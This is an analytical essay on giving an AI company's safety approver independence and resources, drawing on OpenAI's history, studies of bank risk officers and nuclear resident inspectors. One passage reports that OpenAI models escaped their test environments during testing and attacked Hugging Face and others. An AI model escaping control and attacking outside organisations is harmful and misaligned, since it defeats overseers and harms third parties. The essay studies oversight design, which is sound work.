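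Most of the sources said the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another source said the team had struggled to get computing power from the start. Superalignment did research and didn't approve launches, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) lacked computing power. It does show that promising a team a percentage of computing power guarantees little if the executives who made the promise also decide each request.

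More recently, OpenAI has spent heavily on monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that a new system for watching the company's riskiest work added about 20% to the computing cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not pass this expense on to customers. The 20% applies only to that work, not to all of the company's computing, and it does not give the approver a budget. An approver who doubted that the monitoring worked would need separate computing power to test it.

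### Departures and reorganisations

Losing a few experts can weaken an approver more than a budget cut, because few people know how to test a frontier model. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by that August, including John Schulman, a co-founder. When Leike left, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

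OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for this but thought critics had reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside a model's developers can see problems early. But if they also take instructions from the head of research, the approver no longer has anyone whose first job is to check the developers' account. A reasonable compromise is to spread most safety researchers across the company and keep a smaller group of evaluators who report only to the approver.

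AI companies rarely publish figures that show whether their evaluation teams are growing as fast as their workload. A board could ask how many senior evaluators have left, how much experience their replacements have, and how many models each evaluator covers. Paul, Weiss compiled similar figures at Credit Suisse.

### Shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for tests that evaluators already know how to run, but less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people usually find by working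 with a model for a while.

Time and computing power can partly replace each other. A set of tests that needs 12,000 chip-hours takes five days on 100 chips and 50 days on ten. An approver with ten chips and 30 days could finish only 60% of it.

The release of OpenAI's Astra model shows how fast a decision can now come. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the model's release 27 days later, on 3 September, and confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. Four weeks may have been enough, particularly if staff had started on the safeguards earlier, but an approver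 who thought the safeguards needed three months would have had to resist an unusually fast schedule.

There is more direct evidence that release dates affected testing at OpenAI. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of 29 September, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

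The Times had seen the messages, so the account doesn't rest only on the employees' memories. It doesn't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the escape, or show whether the SAG knew of the warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a shorter version of the report, includes OpenAI's statement that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. Still, the executives' reply is a good example of schedule pressure, because the release date had already determined how much monitoring there would be, without anyone having to overrule a safety decision.

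### Which models and records an approver sees

Gomez and colleagues sort the information that internal auditors might need into four kinds, and the list suits an approver too:

- structural information, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- procedural information, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls
- operational information, such as staff interviews, incident records and test results
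- technical information, such as logs, code and the monitoring systems themselves

The two staff reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads contain mostly procedural information. An approver who suspects that a test was too easy or someone left out a bad result needs the raw test results and the logs. Credit Suisse's credit risk team had a similar problem when it could see the size of Archegos's portfolio but not what was in it.

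The approver also needs to see models early. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release for a model at the High threshold, but required them during development only for a model at the higher, Critical threshold. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, which gives reviewers an earlier chance to object. They would be more independent if they could also open a model's test logs without asking the team training it.

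### Comparing ways to secure resources

A company could protect its approver's resources in at least four ways, but an executive under pressure to release a model could bypass any of them.

| Method | What it protects | How to evade it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of research spending | Money and computing power as the company grows | Relabel product work as safety work | Internal auditors check what counts |
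| Board approval of cuts | Existing money and posts | Freeze the budget while the work grows | Report the workload of each evaluator |
| Minimum evaluation period | Time | Start the clock with an unfinished model | Restart it after any significant change |
| Endowment | Money during a dispute or a bad year | Withhold models or computing power | Guarantee access in writing |

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and promises 5%, or $500 million, to safety. If it counts $300 million for filters that stop its chatbot from embarrassing business customers and $120 million for monitoring it would have bought anyway, only $80 million is left for everything else, including the approver's evaluations. The company could also shrink the total by classifying a large training run as a product cost instead of research. To prevent this, the company could promise a minimum amount for the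 approver's own team and let the approver alone decide how to spend it. Research spending is also a poor guide to how much money safety work needs, because the work depends more on how many models the company builds and how dangerous they might be.

Requiring board approval only for cuts is simpler, but a budget can become inadequate without being cut. A team of forty evaluators can assign ten people to each model if the company releases four models a year, but only four people to each if it releases ten. The Basel approach, in which directors approve the whole risk budget, is better because it makes them compare the budget with the coming year's work. The approver should also tell the board about every request for staff or computing power that management refused. OpenAI's directors might then have learned that the Superalignment team wasn't getting its share.

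The effect of a minimum evaluation period depends almost entirely on when it starts. A 30-day minimum counted from 7 August would have delayed Astra's release by three days. The delay might have been much longer if the period had started when evaluators received the final version with all its safeguards. A company could also call a new model a minor update, so the approver should decide which changes restart the period. Urgent fixes need an exception, because waiting a month to repair a security flaw could cause harm.

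An endowment is money that the company permanently gives away to fund the approver's work, much like the separate fund that Caputo proposed for the SAG. A fund of $1 billion that earned 4% a year would provide $40 million annually, even if the chief executive objected to the approver's refusals. But it couldn't buy access to the company's unreleased models. The company could also cut the approver's ordinary budget by $40 million, which would leave the team no better off. The fund should not hold the company's shares, because a refusal that lowered the share price would then reduce the approver's income. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead recovers most of its costs through compulsory fees on licensees.

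A fifth possibility is to make adequate resources a condition of launch. Before deciding on an AI model, the approver would have to certify that the evaluators had the staff, computing power, time and records they needed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal because it is better than choosing blindly. Under this rule, an uninformed approver would not have to choose, because the company could not proceed without the certificate. Executives who wanted a launch would therefore have a reason to pay for the tests.

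The approver could misuse the rule by demanding an ever larger budget, so a board committee would need to settle disputes quickly. Executives might also press the approver to certify resources that were clearly too small. Like a promise not to dismiss the approver, the rule would be harder to break if it were in the company's published safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 companies' frameworks, new laws increasingly use these documents to hold developers to account.

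## Studies of whether independent risk officers make banks safer

The case for protecting a safety approver depends on whether an independent risk officer makes a company safer. Researchers have tested this at banks, which publish much more about their executives, losses and share prices than AI companies do. The results conflict. Banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) had high standing or reported to the board did better in the 2007–2008 crisis. But banks that appointed a CRO held more of the riskiest derivatives, and a law that forced banks to appoint one had no clear effect on risk.

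### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the most direct test of reporting lines. It records how 372 US banks were governed in 2006 and compares their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for size, capital and type of business. Shareholders lost 38% of their money on average.

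For 85 of the larger banks, the researchers could also find out whom the CRO reported to. The CRO reported directly to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. The rest, which had other arrangements or no CRO, served as the comparison.

Shareholders of the seven banks kept about 24 percentage points more of their original investment than shareholders of the comparison banks. Shareholders of the six banks where the CRO reported to the chief executive kept about 28 points less than the comparison group. Over the two years, profits as a percentage of shareholders' equity were 9.5 points higher at the seven banks than at the comparison banks, and 16.6 points lower at the six.

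These differences are large, but they are based on 13 banks. The published statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 7 to 41 points for the gain and 0 to 55 points for the loss, and one unusual bank could change either estimate substantially.

About one bank in eight had a CRO on its executive board, which made no significant difference to returns. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in the year was associated with returns almost 5 points higher. On those figures, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times. Only about 20 of the 85 banks had a risk committee, so seven is a rough guide at best. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its risk committee met 18 times in a year.

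Share returns are also a poor measure of safety. Aebi and colleagues cite a study of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, which found that firms with more independent boards raised more capital during the crisis. This protected lenders at shareholders' expense, so a prudent decision lowered returns. In the American sample, too, banks with more independent boards did no better, and in some tests they did worse. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders welcomed at the time, which directors can do for the sake of profit even when they are independent of the chief executive.

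### An index of the risk officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of risk management at large US bank holding companies. They combined six measures into one index:

- whether the bank has a CRO
- whether the CRO is an executive officer
- whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives
- the CRO's pay as a fraction of the chief executive's
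- whether the directors who oversee risk have financial experience
- how often those directors meet

The pay ratio is a stand-in for influence. A CRO who earns $3 million under a chief executive who earns $10 million scores 0.3. The researchers combined the measures with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that gives the most weight to features that tend to occur together. The weights therefore don't show which feature reduces risk the most.

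Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. The higher return suggests that a strong risk officer need not cost the company money.

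The index captures a CRO's authority better than it captures independence. None of its six measures covers who can dismiss the CRO, and a highly paid CRO may have more to lose by annoying the chief executive.

Benjamin Keys and three co-authors used a similar measure in a 2009 study of mortgage lenders. They calculated the risk manager's share of the total pay of each lender's five best-paid executives, and found that loans from lenders with a higher share were less likely to default. High pay may attract a better risk manager, but it may also reflect that the lender already took risk seriously, so the finding doesn't show that raising a risk manager's pay would reduce defaults.

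### Chief risk officers and risky derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds (credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps), according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If banks had appointed CROs only because their trading was growing, use of both kinds should have increased.

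The researchers suggest two explanations, the first of which concerns the CROs' goals. Risk managers gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when disaster seemed unlikely. They then began to present themselves as able to increase profits by earning the bank more for each unit of risk. Suppose a trading desk has a risk limit of $100 million and uses $60 million of it. A CRO who wants to prevent losses sees the unused $40 million as a safety margin, while one who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns sees it as waste. Pernell told Newswise that CROs saw derivatives as tools to "bring risk up to the edge of allowable limits".

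The accuracy of a risk-adjusted return also depends on how well risk is measured. A contract that pays a small premium in most years but causes a ruinous loss once in 30 years looks excellent on ten years of data that don't include the loss.

The second explanation is that appointing a CRO led other managers to relax. In psychology, moral licensing is people's tendency to feel freer to misbehave after doing something good. Pernell and her colleagues propose an equivalent for organisations, in which trading desk managers police their own risks less because someone senior now has that job.

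A hypothetical example shows how this could make a bank less safe. Suppose the desks catch 80% of bad trades, so 20% get through. The bank then appoints a CRO who catches half of what the desks miss. If the desks stay as careful as they were, 10% of bad trades get through. If they relax and catch only half, 25% get through, more than the 20% that got through without a CRO.

The size of a bank's derivatives holdings is an imperfect measure of its risk, because banks also use derivatives to offset risks they already have. Appointing a CRO also doesn't always have this effect. Many Canadian banks appointed one before the crisis and had far less trouble. Pernell didn't know why, but suggested that Canadian CROs might have had different aims, or that chief executives and large investors there might have restrained them.

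### Do cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

A cautious board may appoint a powerful CRO and also avoid reckless loans. If the bank then survives a crisis, the CRO will seem to deserve the credit. This could produce a strong correlation between powerful CROs and bank survival even if the CROs achieved nothing.

Suppose 50 cautious banks each have a 2% chance of failing in a crisis, and 50 bold banks each have a 10% chance. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones have a strong chief risk officer (CRO), but the CROs don't affect the chance of failure. The banks with a strong CRO would still have an average failure rate of 3.6%, compared with 8.4% for the others, because more of them are cautious.

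Selection bias can also make CROs look worse than they are. A bank that plans to expand in credit derivatives has a good reason to hire a CRO who understands them, so the plan could explain both the hire and the holdings. Selection alone might therefore produce both the favourable results and the unfavourable one.

Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis that followed cannot have caused them. They also allowed for how each bank's shares had done in the financial crisis of 1998, since banks that suffered then tended to suffer again. Among the 75 banks that already existed in 1998, the estimates hardly changed, at 29 points better when the risk officer reported to the board and 32 points worse when the officer reported to the chief executive. This makes it less likely that a long-standing habit of caution explains the result, but the researchers acknowledged that they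 could not rule out other hidden differences.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for changes in risk management unrelated to a bank's own appetite for risk. They used the average change in the index at similar banks, reasoning that a bank partly copies its peers. The method fails if all the banks strengthened their risk management because they saw the same danger coming, since that would also have led them to take fewer risks.

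### When the law required a chief risk officer

A better test would use banks that didn't choose to have a CRO. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it nearly provided one by requiring a risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets and a CRO at those with at least $50 billion. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) measured the change in risk at banks that had to make changes to comply and subtracted the change at banks that already complied. This should remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, including the rest of the act.

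The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price varied from day to day, and it fell in both groups after the law. Among the 52 banks in the risk committee test, risk fell no further at the 14 that had to create a committee than at the other 38. The CRO test covered 23 banks, of which 19 already had a CRO and only four had to appoint one. After allowing for other differences, risk at those four ended up higher relative to the other 19, by about 23% of the typical bank's risk.

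That figure deserves little weight. The 19 comparison banks had become riskier during the crisis than the four, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it and found no sign that a compulsory risk committee reduced risk. They couldn't do the same for CROs because only three suitable banks were near $50 billion.

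*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a later version of the study, which extended the data to 2018 and used five measures of risk, including bad loans and the likelihood of default. Across 120 variations of the tests, oversight was associated with significantly lower risk in 3%, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. The 3% is about what chance would produce. The 14% looks more worrying, though the variations are far from being 120 separate pieces of evidence because they reused the same few banks.

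The study is good evidence that legally requiring banks to have a CRO doesn't do much. It is weaker evidence about independence, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues could see from company filings whether a bank had a CRO but not whether the CRO reported to the risk committee in practice. Some banks may have appointed a CRO but given them no power. Drexel University's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) also points out that the banks with the most to gain may have appointed a CRO years earlier. The requirement would then have affected only banks that had little use for one.

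How a board uses its powers may matter more than whether it has a risk committee. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks after regulators raised their standards, found that performance and tail risk were closely associated with whether the board set a risk appetite, a statement of how much risk the bank is willing to take. This correlation may arise because cautious banks are more likely to adopt good practices.

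### A model of when independence fails

*Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), presents a theoretical model in which a trader proposes an investment and a risk manager approves or rejects it. In the model, the risk manager is useful mainly because the trader anticipates a rejection and proposes something better.

The trader can choose between a safe and a risky investment with the same average payoff, each of which succeeds when the other fails. Both people see a signal, such as a research report, that points to the investment more likely to succeed. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, and gains more if the risky investment succeeds, so the difficult case is when the signal favours the safe one.

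Let *q* be the probability that the signal is right. Let *A* be the chance that the risk manager approves an investment and *G* the trader's reward if it succeeds. The trader proposes the safe investment if

*q* × *A*(safe) × *G*(safe) > (1 − *q*) × *A*(risky) × *G*(risky).

The risk manager compares the expected reward from an investment with the varying cost of tying up the bank's capital. Suppose the signal is 70% reliable and the risk manager earns the same reward whichever investment succeeds. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the cost of capital is equally likely to be anything from zero up to that reward. The risk manager then approves the safe investment 70% of the time and the risky one 30%. As a result, the trader proposes the safe investment unless success with the risky one would pay the trader more than 5.4 times as much. Without a risk manager, the trader would choose the risky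 investment if success paid more than 2.3 times as much.

The table gives this ratio for other cases. A higher number means that the trader is harder to tempt.

| Reliability of the signal | No risk manager | Risk manager with equal pay for either success | Risk manager paid double if the risky investment succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 40.5 |

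Independence achieves little when the signal is poor, because the risk manager then has little more reason to reject one investment than the other. A risk manager who shares in the upside can be worse than having no risk manager. The trader always earns more from a successful risky investment, so the trader always proposes one when the ratio is below 1. Steeper pay for traders also makes the risk manager ineffective, because it raises the traders' reward above the ratio in the table.

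The trader may also offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a better-paid job on the trading side. Suppose the signal is again 70%, and success is worth 5 to the trader with the risky investment and 1 with the safe one. Either success is worth 1 to the risk manager. Without favours, the trader proposes the safe investment, because 5 is below the 5.4 at which the risky one becomes the better proposal. But a favour worth 0.6 would raise the risky investment's chance of approval from 30% to 90%. The trader would then expect to gain 0.81 from proposing it, after deducting the favour, compared with 0.49 from the safe one.

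Landier and colleagues also describe a remedy in which the bank charges more for capital when an investment goes against the signal. This makes the risk manager less willing to approve the investment, and in the model a large enough surcharge always works. In practice, the bank has to know when to impose it, and with a signal that is right 55% of the time, it would penalise an investment that had a 45% chance of being the right one.

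### Can both sets of findings be true?

Power makes a CRO more effective, but the CRO's goal may not be to prevent disasters. The simplest explanation for the studies' differing results, that powerful CROs help and token ones don't, fits the findings on reporting lines and Dodd-Frank but not the research on derivatives. In Pernell's account, banks promoted their risk experts to top management and gave them much more power, which the experts used to encourage derivatives.

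The findings on derivatives also conflict directly. According to Aebi and colleagues, an early version of Ellul and Yerramilli's study found that banks with a high index traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. How each team defined a CRO may partly explain the disagreement. Ellul and Yerramilli included chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with responsibility for the whole bank. Balasubramanyan and colleagues note that every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO under this definition by 2008, so differences in the index by then came mostly from pay, rank and the board. Pernell and her colleagues compared banks with and without a CRO.

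Both findings could therefore be correct. Creating the post may have encouraged banks to take more risk on average, while the banks whose CRO had the highest standing did better than the rest. However, none of these studies tests both claims on the same banks with the same definitions.

### What carries over to AI companies

Bank estimates such as the 24-point advantage of reporting to the board can't be used to calculate how much safer an AI company would be if its safety approver did the same. Even in a sample of 85 banks, the comparison was between only seven banks and six others, and there are fewer leading AI developers than that.

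A similar study of AI companies would be nearly impossible because the harms are rare. Suppose a company with a weak approver has a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a strong approver halves that chance. A researcher would need about 2,300 years of records for each kind of company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With three companies of each kind, collecting those records would take about 770 years.

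Bank researchers avoid this problem by using daily share prices, which partly reflect a bank's risk even when no bank fails. This method works less well for AI because an AI company's share price reflects little of the harm its models could do to outsiders.

The mechanisms described in the bank studies apply to AI companies better than the numerical results do. Like the banks, an AI company can give its approver the wrong goal by treating the job as finding a way to release each model under the company's safety framework. A model that scores just under a danger threshold would then count as a success, much as a fully used risk limit did at a bank. The board could guard against this by putting the approver's goal in writing and asking how much safety margin each approval left.

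The conditions that make independence fail in the model are also common at AI companies. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often hard to interpret, developers can gain a great deal from a launch, and many approvers own shares. A senior research job is an obvious favour to offer them. As a rough equivalent of the surcharge, a company could automatically require stronger safeguards or more testing after a worrying result, so that the approver would not have to argue for them each time. Like the surcharge, this would help only to the extent that the tests were informative.

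Licensing is more dangerous when the developers know the model better than the approver does, because the approver can't easily replace the checks the developers stop making. A company could watch for licensing by counting the problems that development teams find before the evaluators see a model. If that number fell after the company appointed an approver, and the evaluators began to find more, the developers would probably be leaving the checks to others.

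A large developer could run an experiment on its many smaller decisions, such as whether to let staff use an updated model for a new task. It could tell a random half of the teams that the approver's staff would check their work, then check every team's work. If the teams that expected a check submitted work with more mistakes, that would be evidence of licensing, while fewer mistakes would mean that expecting a check made them more careful. The company would have results within months, though small decisions may be a poor guide to how people behave before a major launch.

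## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Resident inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unlike the chief risk officers in the bank studies, who all worked for the companies they were supposed to restrain. The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at reactors for almost fifty years, and one of the industry's most serious near-accidents happened at a plant that had them on site.

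### How the programme began

Until the late 1970s, inspectors travelled to nuclear plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. A trial began in June 1974 with two inspectors posted where they could cover four reactor sites between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the use of resident inspectors in 1977, and they began work at 20 sites in 1978.

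In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC had planned to have 49 inspectors on site by that September but had only 40, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident. Its action plan after the accident called for at least one resident inspector at every operating site. It reached that goal by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

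Every plant now has at least two resident inspectors. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, reported 119 inspectors at 57 locations. The inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems its own staff reported. They also hear safety complaints from workers. The licensee's quality assurance staff check some of the same work, but the licensee pays them.

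Two resident inspectors working 40 hours a week can cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours. The NRC therefore asks them to do some of their inspections at night and on weekends, but its staff still don't see most of what happens at a plant.

### Access, shares and social life

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a licensee to provide rent-free office space on request for the resident inspectors' exclusive use (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The office must give the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy", so a worker can report a hazard without a manager listening. The text published by FindLaw suggests 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. The NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment.

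Once residents have met the identification, security and radiation rules, they also have the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees. Plant staff are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A resident can therefore observe a repair at three in the morning without giving the company time to prepare, as a scheduled audit would.

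Other rules restrict residents' ties to the licensee. NRC ethics rules bar residents, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies on a list the agency publishes, which includes nuclear plant owners. A resident could not hold company shares like the $20 million in the first section's illustration. Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They must disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. They must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, which gives them something to compare their own plant with.

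### How a finding gets its colour

The NRC rates the safety significance of its inspectors' findings as green, white, yellow or red. Where it can calculate the risk, the rating depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Rating | Increase in yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | The licensee fixes the problem, with no extra inspection |
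| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | The most extensive inspection, and possibly orders |

In a hypothetical case, a resident walking through the plant notices that a valve on the pipe feeding a backup cooling pump is closed when it should be open. The resident tells the control room, and the operators open it. According to the logs, someone closed the valve for a test 73 days earlier and forgot to reopen it.

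The resident then briefs a supervisor in the regional office. If the supervisor agrees that the matter needs more work, a risk specialist estimates how much the closed valve raised the risk of core damage. Suppose losing the pump raised the chance of core damage from 2 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000, an increase of 3 in 100,000. The valve was closed for a fifth of a year, so the increase for the year was 6 in a million, which is rated white. If the valve had been closed all year, the same mistake would have been rated yellow.

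For any finding worse than green, a panel of NRC managers agrees on a preliminary rating, which the licensee can contest in writing or at a meeting. The NRC enters the final rating in a table called the Action Matrix, along with the plant's other results, such as its number of unplanned shutdowns. It uses the table to determine how much extra inspection the plant gets. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025), white, yellow and red findings generally lead to supplemental inspections. Several serious findings together can put a plant in a category where the NRC won't let it operate.

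The resident has no veto in this process. The licence requires operators to shut the reactor down in certain conditions, such as some kinds of leak. A resident can point out that one of these conditions applies, but only the agency can issue an order.

The resident therefore depends heavily on the supervisor. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed violations that inspectors found at nuclear plants, but did not substantiate it. The investigators found that the supervisor and at least one inspector had sometimes disagreed, but that in some cases the supervisor had later accepted the inspector's view or acted on it. An overruled inspector can also use the NRC's formal procedures for staff who disagree with their managers.

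### What the licensee doesn't control

The resident's position looks strong compared with the four protections that an AI company might give its safety approver. Residents report to a regional office, not to the plant's management. The licensee can complain about an inspector but can't dismiss one, and career federal employees can generally appeal against dismissal once they have finished a trial period. The NRC pays residents on a special salary schedule, with incentives to relocate and to stay, and no part of their pay rises when the reactor runs for longer. NRC managers decide on promotions.

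The inspection budget is less secure. The NRC bills a licensee for the hours its inspectors spend on the plant. The licensee can't cut off the inspectors' funding by refusing to pay, but it saves money whenever the NRC decides to inspect less. Regional managers must provide enough inspectors "within budget limitations", so the programme depends on whoever sets the agency's budget and priorities.

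The licensee also controls much of the evidence. Its employees write the logs, take most of the measurements and decide how to describe a problem in a report. Free access lets residents check any of this, but they cannot check all of it, so they have to know what to look for.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in almost the opposite position from a resident inspector, with formal power to withhold approval but an employer that wants to launch. Neither arrangement gives one person both independence and the power to stop something. The NRC deliberately separates the two so that a single mistaken inspector can't cut off a region's electricity. The drawback is that an inspector's warning has to pass through several layers of management before it has any effect.

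### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, which FirstEnergy then ran. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. Dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, run through the top of the reactor vessel (the head) for the control rods.

In early 2001 another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could break off and let the cooling water escape. Davis-Besse was among 14 plants due for inspection that autumn, according to CBS News. Inspecting the nozzles meant shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for the next refuelling stop, planned for the end of March 2002.

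NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy resisted, and the agency shelved the order and agreed to a compromise date of 16 February 2002. NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, found in the agency's internal records that many NRC staff and managers had been worried about safety at the plant.

The plant shut down on 16 February as agreed, according to NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole beside it about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the incident the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile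 Island.

The hole had grown over several years, with many signs of a problem. Boric acid kept coating the plant's air coolers, and rust-coloured particles kept clogging the filters of its radiation monitors. During the refuelling shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector saw a picture, which GAO reproduced, of the vessel head covered in rust and boric acid. Plant managers had the same evidence but left much of the boric acid on the head, even though they could not inspect the steel underneath without removing it.

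The NRC rated the finding red. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency set up a special panel, which listed the actions FirstEnergy had to complete before restarting the reactor. The list covered safety culture and management as well as equipment. Davis-Besse stayed shut for more than two years.

### Why the NRC missed it

Independence would have prevented only some of the failures that contributed to Davis-Besse. The residents' failure was mainly one of attention and expertise. They knew of signs of leaks and corrosion, but GAO found that they did not recognise the importance of these signs or fully pass the information on. A veto would not have helped, because they did not realise they had a reason to use it. The NRC responded with more training in detecting corrosion and leakage, among other changes. Its Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force made 51 recommendations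 for preventing a repeat.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the company's Davis-Besse plant less and asked fewer questions. The regional office was busy with plants that looked worse, and for part of the late 1990s Davis-Besse did not have its full number of resident inspectors. Concentrating scarce inspectors on the worst plants is reasonable, but it fails when a plant has a good reputation because nobody has found its problems.

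Headquarters made an error of judgement in letting the plant run until February. The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown for this kind of problem, so its staff borrowed guidance for approving licence changes and did not always follow it. GAO concluded that the staff's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted.

The strongest evidence that independence failed comes from the NRC's inspector general. In December 2002 he reported that staff had let FirstEnergy delay the inspection by about six weeks, largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the company, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. He linked their concern to one of the agency's performance goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees. Overseers who cannot own a company's shares can still give its finances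 too much weight if their employer encourages it.

The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the finding. In a January 2003 letter, the NRC (2003) called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and argued that the order had become unnecessary once FirstEnergy agreed to shut down early. That explains why the agency didn't issue the order, but it leaves open whether staff would have accepted a February date if a December shutdown had cost the company nothing. The NRC (2004) also complained that GAO's draft report lacked balance.

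The six weeks probably mattered less than the picture from 2000. Most of the steel was already gone by the end of 2001, and an inspection then would have found almost the same hole. If anyone had investigated the rust two years earlier, the plant could have stopped the leak while the damage was much smaller.

FirstEnergy had also misled the agency. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the head, and agreed to pay $28 million. NRC headquarters had relied on that information when it chose the February date. The resident inspectors could have contradicted it only if they had understood what they had seen.

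### Moving inspectors on

A resident inspector who sees the same people every day may start to trust them too readily or accept the plant's faults as normal. To reduce this risk, the NRC limits how long a resident stays at one plant. From 1997 the maximum was seven years.

An inspector who has watched boric acid build up on the reactor vessel head for five years may stop noticing it, while a newcomer might ask why nobody has cleaned it off. But the newcomer doesn't know what the head looked like five years ago, which workers speak frankly, or which pump has always made an odd noise. The NRC tries to preserve some of this knowledge by having the departing and new inspectors overlap for about three months.

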